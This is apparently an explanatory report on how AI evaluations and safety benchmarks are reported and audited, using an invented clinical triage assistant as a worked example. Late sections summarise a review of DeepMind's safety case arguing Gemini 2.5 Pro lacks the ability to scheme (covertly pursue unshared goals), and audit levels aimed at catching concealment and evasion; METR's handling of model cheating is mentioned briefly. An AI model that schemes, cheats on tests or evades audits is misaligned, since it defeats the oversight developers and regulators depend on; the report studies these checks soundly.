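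Some criteria also allow a developer to comply by admitting that it didn't do something. For full credit, a report must state whether the developer preregistered how it would interpret the results, but "no" is an acceptable answer. CONSORT-AI's item on error analysis also allows such an admission. Admitting an omission is still better than not mentioning it, because readers can then hold it against the developer.

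STREAM's demand for uncertainty measures is looser than it looks. One of its "gold standard" examples gives a score of 47.3% from ten runs of a benchmark, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another example with the same score gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between runs, two standard errors come to

2 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.2 points

which is exactly half the width of the interval. The interval therefore appears to cover only the variation between runs, and so to describe benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the choice of questions matters too. With 50 independent questions, each marked right or wrong, the interval could be as wide as about ±14 points. STREAM doesn't require developers to specify which of these uncertainties they are reporting.

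McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can meet the standard. They also warn readers not to use STREAM scores to judge whether a model is safe.

### Guidance on running the tests

The Network's guidance covers how to run a test and is the only one of the three documents in the table that clearly calls for error analysis. It tells evaluators to keep full logs, read transcripts and sort failures into categories so they can track patterns across runs. For large tests, it suggests automated scanners, which evaluators should check against human labels on a representative sample.

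However, it treats this work mainly as debugging and doesn't ask for error severity or results by subgroup. It also directs evaluators particularly to failed runs and odd outputs, so they may correct only the faults that lower the score.

The guidance calls tuning and testing on the same items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Keeping 250 of the 1,000 invented triage messages for the final score would widen the interval around 92% from about ±1.7 points to ±3.4. A footnote adds that the number of tuning items matters more than their share of the total, so the triage developer could reasonably tune on 200 messages and keep nearly 800 for the final test.

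The guidance explains that a precise definition of what a test measures limits the claims its results can support. But it does not cover interpretation, so it gives evaluators little help in deciding how far a score generalises. It also leaves out human uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of safeguards, and refers readers elsewhere for most agent-specific problems.

NIST's draft goes further and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, and researchers at Princeton University urged NIST in their comments to make reliability a main objective too.

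None of these documents fits a service like the triage assistant well. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a closer fit. It sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, including a system's effects in actual use. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

### Which model did they test?

VERSIO-AI addresses a more basic omission that often leaves readers unable to tell which system a result describes. *Frontier Lag*, the audit behind it, searched for academic papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records, of which 18,574 passed an automated check that they evaluated such models. The audit covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

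An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text gave the date of testing. Among papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts said whether reasoning was turned on.

The audit also compared the tested models with the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested models and the best one grew by about 4 points a year.

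The audit had to estimate most testing dates, so the size of that gap is uncertain, though its direction is more secure. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. It may be smaller in these papers because careful authors are more likely both to give dates and to use recent models, or the estimated dates for the other papers may be too late.

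*Frontier Lag* is concerned with what readers infer from the papers' results. If a small, old model fails at a dangerous task and the abstract reports that "AI" fails at it, a safety assessor may be falsely reassured. If an abstract generalises in the same way from a failure at triage, a health service may reject a newer product that would have worked. *Frontier Lag* doesn't claim that the results are wrong, or that newer models would have done better on the same tasks.

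The audit illustrates how such choices might combine. If nine settings each preserved 95% of a model's performance, and their effects multiplied, the test would show only 63% of what the model could do (0.95⁹). At 90% each, it would show 39%. Real settings interact, and one can make up for another, so these figures show only that several small restrictions can have a large combined effect.

### Missing settings in published results

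*Evaluation Cards* found similar gaps outside academic papers. Its monitoring tool combines a shared repository of evaluation results with automatically generated benchmark descriptions. The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic details needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt. When a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside party's records contained 16.6% of these details and the developer's contained none. Some of these details may exist in places the tool didn't search, so developers may have published more than the records contain.

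Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. Different harnesses could explain many of these differences, but readers can't check this without the settings. The differences also make the single-party results more worrying, because those have no second result that could reveal a problem.

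Developers may also be disclosing less. *Frontier Lag* cites a 2026 report that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Changes in the index's questions or the companies it covers could account for part of the fall.

### From pass rates to risk

A further problem is that safety benchmark scores often don't measure risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 (79%), the main or only measure was a proportion, such as the share of harmful prompts that the model refused. Reports typically gave this as a single number without a confidence interval. Some called it a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, although it describes only the prompts in the test.

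Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Only 72 specified which risks they did not cover. Disclosing doubts about labels was more common, and *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94% of the benchmarks did so.

To connect a score with actual use, Yu and colleagues propose weighting it by how common each kind of request is:

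estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, using refusal rates from a benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below shows their results recalculated as requests per million queries.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Unrefused requests per million |
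|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The paper gives 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These figures don't follow from its formula and put the two categories in the wrong order. Its main point still holds after the correction. The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800.

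The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be far more blatant. It also counts every unrefused request equally. Self-harm is the least frequent category in the table, but one bad answer about it could lead to a death. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend combining frequency with severity.

Developers may not rely on such benchmarks for their own decisions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four of them in industry. Those in industry did not use published benchmarks and described internal evaluations based on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures. One participant said they didn't really know whether anyone had adopted a benchmark their team had published. Another thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks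 for public relations.

Five people recruited through social media and the researchers' own contacts can't show how common this is. If it is common, a reader who sees only benchmark scores may be missing the evidence behind a release decision. One of STREAM's criteria would help by requiring developers to explain how much each test, and any other evidence, contributed to their conclusions.

### Reports on particular models

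The largest developers publish a good deal about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to assess reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, so each company could have improved its own by following its competitors' examples.

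McCaslin and colleagues credit OpenAI and Anthropic for reporting how long they expected a model just below a danger threshold to stay below it. They also describe how OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change probably improved the test, since it removed the clues in the answer options, but readers could no longer compare the score with published results for the original version.

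In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in earlier reports unless the same table includes both. OpenAI also tested differences for statistical significance and found no significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the previous production model on most categories of disallowed content, with gore among the exceptions.

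OpenAI describes the two models as performing "comparably" in those categories. That conclusion is justified only if the interval is narrow enough to rule out a meaningful decline. OpenAI used deliberately difficult prompts in this test, so the scores are more useful for comparing the models than for predicting how often either will fail in ordinary use.

Outside evaluators sometimes describe their test conditions more fully. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reported that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. On its knowledge tests, the model scored higher than any human expert had. SecureBio called the results on longer practical tasks strong but "less conclusive".

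These details let a reader judge the scope of the result. Switching off the filter made sense for a capability test because an attacker might get past it. But the evaluators had only about a week, and the model could have changed before release. For such cases, STREAM requires an estimate of how much the tested version differs from the released one.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol has the clearest link between error analysis and a headline result. It gives separate estimates for three ways of handling cheating.

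### Reasons for leaving things out

Some details are dangerous to publish, such as a sample question about modifying a pathogen with a good answer, which might help someone do it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the sensitive parts and stating how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. The developer can give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM doesn't penalise omissions handled this way.

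The reliability of such a statement depends on the body's access, so it should specify what the body examined and for how long. The danger justifies fewer omissions than developers might like, because the number of questions, a confidence interval or the result of a search for leaked test items would not enable anyone to build a weapon.

Developers also have a good reason to keep test questions or answers private, which the Network recommends to reduce the risk of contamination. Another way to reduce that risk is an outside test on data that developers never see, such as NIST's new programme. PYMNTS reports that NIST has cautioned against overinterpreting early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. A secret test also needs a good public description, since readers can't inspect the questions.

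Time pressure is harder to address because companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases where staff had only hours or days to consider the results. They offer a template to save time and propose that developers disclose how much time the safety team had. Many of their criteria can be met with a few sentences about work the evaluators have already done.

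The checks that STREAM leaves out take longer. Having two reviewers read the errors blind may take days, and they can't start until the model has produced its answers. A search for leaked test items can start earlier, because it needs only the test and the training data. A developer could run most of it while the model is still training, so a short gap between the final tests and release is a weak reason to skip it.

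Finally, filling in forms is tedious. *Evaluation Cards* notes that developers have rarely adopted documentation that they must complete by hand, and that separate checklists make teams repeat the same work. Its tool therefore collects details automatically from existing records. But it can't collect details that nobody recorded, and the median benchmark in the tool had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

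*Frontier Lag* proposes that journal editors enforce its checklist, and that funders make grants conditional on disclosure and pay for access to current models. This could work for academic papers, but a company that publishes its own report needs neither an editor nor a grant, so pressure would have to come from its customers or regulators.

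## Writing and judging the assurance report

Customers and regulators can press for better reports only if they know what to ask for, and there is too much advice to follow all of it. *Evaluation Cards* collected 730 recommendations on evaluating AI from 52 studies and found that many more dealt with disclosure than with how to run the tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project, proposes a format for concise summaries because inconsistent reports often leave essential questions unanswered.

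### A minimum content list

The list below is also meant to be short. It is a synthesis, and no standards body has adopted it. It combines items from medical and AI reporting standards with the checks for leaks and shortcuts that those standards often omit. An assurance report that generalises from a benchmark should state:

1. the decision it will inform, a claim that could turn out false, the threshold for passing and who set that threshold
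2. the exact version of the system, the harness, the test dates and any difference from what users will get
3. where the test items came from, and what happened to each one between collection and the final score
4. what the evaluators fixed before seeing results, how many variants they tried and what they changed later
5. how they checked for leaked items, and how large a leak each check could have missed
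6. what trivial rules score on the same items, and the system's results for each source of data
7. which differences between the test and actual use they tested, and which they didn't
8. the results with intervals, counting each kind of error separately
9. the analysis of the errors
10. the use that the evidence supports, the conditions on that use and the changes that would end it
11. who did the testing, who paid them and what they could examine

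The tenth item matters because systems change. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the conditions each conclusion rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and treating the conclusion as lapsed when one of them changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material.

### Matching the words to the evidence

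*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between claims, evidence and arguments, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. The developer of the invented triage assistant left out the argument by going straight from 92% accuracy to "performs well at triage".

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of hiring software that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer who rejects a low-scoring applicant as lacking diligence has gone beyond the evidence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions. The paper proposes that institutions write a "Validity Case", which ties each claim to its evidence and to the uses that evidence permits. If the evidence falls short, the institution must narrow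 the use, get more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider decisions it has already made.

Safety engineers call anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of unexpected turbulence at higher altitudes, which is a defeater for the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind. The table gives a defeater for each of the five kinds of claim, again using the invented triage assistant.

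| Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | Wording the evidence permits | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on these items | Saved outputs, the exact version and harness, and a checked answer key | "Version 2.1 marked 920 of these 1,000 messages correctly" | Rescoring the saved outputs gives a different total |
| Performance on similar items | A random sample from a defined population, new to the model, with an interval that allows for groups | "We estimate that it is 90% to 94% accurate on messages to this inbox" | Accuracy is clearly lower on messages that arrived after training |
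| Performance under named changes | A test of each change, with its own interval | "It did as well at the second clinic, to within 3 points. We tested no others" | An unacceptable loss under any one of the changes |
| Performance in actual use | A trial of the whole service that measures what happens to patients | "Urgent patients at the three trial clinics got replies sooner" | Waiting times don't improve, or new harms outweigh the gain |
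| Near-absence of a rare serious failure | Many independent cases where the failure could occur, and reasons from outside the test | "It missed none of 299 heart-attack messages, so its miss rate on such messages is probably below 1%" | Enough misses to push the upper bound over the limit, or an untested kind of case that is common in use |

The developer should write the last column before the test, like the rest of the plan. Some defeaters do more damage than others. A failure at the second clinic doesn't affect the estimate for the first, but a mistake in the saved outputs undermines every estimate calculated from them.

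### The error section

The error section should begin with the number of cases the evaluators collected, excluded and scored, and their reasons for each exclusion. A table of errors by type and severity should come next. Readers need both type and severity because common errors can have little potential for harm. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency-department visits, in which 42% of the summaries contained made-up information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, yet the average potential harm was low.

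Subgroup results should include the number of cases and an interval for each group, and a note of which groups the evaluators had planned to examine. A group with only ten urgent cases still belongs in the table, because its wide interval shows how uncertain the result is.

The report should then state how many people adjudicated the cases, what information they couldn't see, how often they agreed before discussion, and whether they reviewed successes as well as errors. It should give the number of faulty items they found in each group and the score before and after correction. For each suspected cause, it should describe the test that supports it or state that nobody has tested it.

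Readers also need a few examples. The evaluators should pick one of each type at random and add the most serious error. (With patients' messages they would have to paraphrase, and say so.)

The last part covers what the analysis could not have found and what the errors mean for use. The defeater template by Gohar and colleagues is useful here. It has fields for who found the problem and how, in which version, what risk remains after the fix, and what should prompt another review. It also records which objections the team rejected and why, for later reviewers. Gohar and colleagues based the template's 16 criteria on 46 papers and their own experience. They have tried it on two systems but have not yet studied whether it helps other people.

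### A one-page specimen

The developer might report on the invented triage assistant as follows. The main figures come from the error analysis, and the comparison with the duty nurse is new.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the assistant should sort the inbox in place of the duty nurse |
| Planned claim | It catches more than 90% of urgent messages, wrongly flags at most 10% of others, and catches at least as many urgent messages as the duty nurse. The service set these limits before the test |
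| System | Version 2.1 with the settings archived on 1 March, run once through the live inbox software. We chose it from ten variants on separate messages |
| Messages | 1,060 drawn at random from last year's inbox, one per patient, all in English from adults. We excluded 60 on which two nurses disagreed. Of the other 1,000, 100 were urgent |
| Leaks | We don't know what the underlying model was trained on. Accuracy was 92% on these messages and 90% on 500 that arrived after that model's release |
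| Shortcuts | A program that flags every forwarded message makes as many errors of each kind, but misses all 20 urgent messages that patients sent directly. The assistant caught 14 of them |
| Results | It caught 80 of 100 urgent messages (95% interval 71% to 87%) and wrongly flagged 60 of the other 900 (5% to 8%). The duty nurse caught 91 of the same 100 |
| Errors | 15 of the 20 misses could have been catastrophic and 5 serious. All 60 false alarms were minor |
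| Adjudication | Two nurses reviewed the 80 errors and 230 random successes blind. They agreed on 95% before discussion (κ about 0.8). After a third nurse settled the rest, they had found no wrong labels |
| Subgroup (unplanned) | It missed 8 of 10 urgent messages from people writing in English as a second language (49% to 94%). The duty nurse caught all ten. It caught 78 of the other 90 (78% to 92%) |
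| Suspected cause | Unusual wording. Rewriting this group's messages in fluent English fixed 11 of 15 errors, and rerunning the originals fixed one |
| Example (paraphrased) | "Since morning it is like somebody sits on my chest." Marked "not urgent" |
| Unknowns | Borderline messages, messages from parents, urgent problems too rare to appear in the test, and how nurses will respond to the flags |
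| Conclusion | The planned claim fails. The assistant should not replace the duty nurse |
| Narrower claim | As a second check after the duty nurse has sorted the inbox, it would have flagged 5 of the 9 urgent messages that the nurse missed (27% to 81%), at a cost of up to 53 false alarms |
| Condition | The duty nurse marks second-language messages while sorting, and a second nurse checks them instead of the assistant. This applies until the assistant catches at least 96 of 100 new urgent messages from this group |
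| Expires | On 1 September, or earlier if the assistant, the underlying model or the inbox software changes |
| Testers | The developer ran the test and paid the reviewing nurses |

The developer's original 92% figure appears only in the entry on leaks, because it supports neither the planned claim nor the narrower one.

The developer might prefer to drop the second-language messages and report that 87% of urgent messages were caught. That figure would still miss the target, and it would be a form of selection, since removing the group with the worst result always raises the overall figure. The claim about a second check is similarly weak because the developer thought of it after seeing the results, so the service should confirm it on new messages. Until then, a nurse still reads every message, so if the claim is wrong it will probably just waste some time, unless the duty nurse starts to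 sort less carefully because a second check follows.

Meeting the condition will be slow. The service gets 50 messages a day, 5% of them from second-language writers, and a fifth of those are urgent. That makes one urgent message from a second-language writer every two days, so collecting 100 would take about 200 days. The developer would do better to ask other clinics for old messages.

### Judging somebody else's report

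A reader should start with the checks that take minutes and could show that the claim is unsupported. Does the conclusion describe the same version, users and use as the test? How many test cases were of the kind that matters, such as urgent messages? What would a trivial rule have scored? Which group did worst, and how bad were the worst errors? If the claim passes these checks, it is worth doing the slower ones for leaked test data, wrong labels and statistical mistakes.

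*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the first of these questions can reveal. In the safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer doesn't share. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and Gemini had done poorly on tests of each. The review examined the scope of this argument, the strength of its evidence and how much confidence it deserved.

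The plainest problem was scope. DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the evidence covered only harm through scheming in an internal deployment. DeepMind described that deployment so loosely that the reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, as an example of harm that involved no stealth. This is a good objection to the broad claim, but a weaker one to a claim about scheming alone, since the outage was an accident.

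The reviewers weighed the evidence by asking whether each result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached much the same verdict on situational awareness. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it needed to change a configuration file, so the eleven tasks amounted to far fewer separate tests. A model could also fail the tasks because it was bad at using tools.

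DeepMind did not estimate its confidence in the main claim or explain why the doubts it had listed were acceptable. The reviewers gave no estimate either, because they thought one would be useful only once the argument was sound.

Six people spent about four person-months on this review, with little contact with DeepMind. They judged DeepMind's document by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. If the document was only research, the missing engineering documents matter less, but the main claim is still too broad. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and publishing its tests, without which they could not have done the review.

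The team members had many of their concerns when they first read the safety case on their own. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected it early and asked for what was missing. They also advise reviewers to decide which parts of an argument are weakest before reading the developer's own assessment.

Other signs of trouble are easy to spot:

- percentages without the number of cases behind them
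- "no failures found", without the failure rate that the test could have detected
- corrections to the answer key that only ever raise the score
- a threshold just below the result, with no date or reason
- a comparison between systems run in different harnesses

None of these proves that the claim is false, but each justifies a question to the developer.

A reader can use a rule from Mukundan and colleagues to choose between refusing a claim, narrowing it and asking for more tests. When the evidence leaves a range of possible values, they ask whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in that range. The triage service wanted to replace its duty nurse if the assistant caught more than 90% of urgent messages. The interval runs from 71% to 87%, so replacing the nurse is unjustified at every value and the service should refuse the claim. For people writing in their first language,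 the interval runs from 78% to 92%, so more testing could settle whether the assistant catches more than 90% of their urgent messages. Until then, the service can use the assistant only in ways that would be safe even if it caught 78%.

Mukundan and colleagues point out that more of the same testing won't help if two explanations fit every observation equally well. To find out how far the assistant relies on forwarding, the reader should ask the developer to add and remove the "FWD" rather than collect another 10,000 messages from the same inbox.

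### Relying on an outside audit

Few readers have four person-months to spare, and developers keep much of the evidence private. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that independent auditors with access to private information check the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. They suggest four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far a reader can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
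|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Usually a few weeks; queries to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | In three weeks, they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months; partial access to the system's internals, sample logs and staff interviews | They reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
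| 3 (high) | Years; full access and continuous monitoring | The company carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

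Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become so by the middle of the year, and called level 4 infeasible for the time being. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and might carry out such audits.)

An assurance level describes how much the auditors verified for themselves, not how safe the system is. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A higher level also does not make a test result apply more widely. An auditor who reproduces a company's benchmark score confirms that the company reported it honestly, but the benchmark may still contain shortcuts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether tests are valid and realistic, but acknowledge that these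 audits do not yet have detailed, generally accepted criteria.

The level 1 example also leaves out how many attacks the auditors tried, so a reader can't work out what success rate they could have missed.

### Objections

A developer could fill in all eleven items of the content list with statements that are true but useless. Brundage and colleagues share this worry, noting that companies tend to optimise for whatever a standard measures, and that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case improves understanding only in organisations that don't treat it as a "compliance deliverable". Writing a claim's defeater in advance gives some protection, because readers can then see if the claim fails. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.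 This would catch careless work better than a checklist, but someone would have to pay for both audits.

Cost is a serious problem for small developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Those figures are for frontier companies, and a triage report would need much less. At 80 messages a day, two nurses could each review all 310 messages in the specimen in about four days. Evidence about broad claims and rare failures is expensive, so a developer who can't afford it can make a narrower claim. Small developers shouldn't be held to a lower standard of evidence for the same claim, because a missed heart attack is just as dangerous whoever built the system. This favours large competitors, who can afford to claim more, but clinics could reduce the advantage by pooling their test messages.

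Publishing details can spoil a test or help someone cause harm, so both groups of researchers would give some readers more information than others. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. They would also forbid companies from keeping test questions or training on them without the auditor's consent, and would plant marked data in the tests so that auditors could detect a breach. Barrett and colleagues want developers to say when they have withheld evidence and explain its role in the argument. Outsiders still have to trust whoever saw the withheld evidence, so the report should name the auditors and describe their access.

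The hardest objection to answer is that nobody with agreed authority has set most of the thresholds. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require AI companies to have safety policies but specify little about what those policies must achieve. DeepMind has written that society should decide which harms count as severe. Barrett and colleagues couldn't review the safety case without a definition of such harm, so they drew on British and American ones and settled on losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

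Other people may want a different limit, but they can now see which one the reviewers used. A developer can make its own limit equally clear by naming whoever chose it, giving their reasons and publishing enough figures for readers to apply a different one. A clinic that will accept no more than one missed urgent message in twenty can then reject the triage assistant, whatever limit the first service chose.
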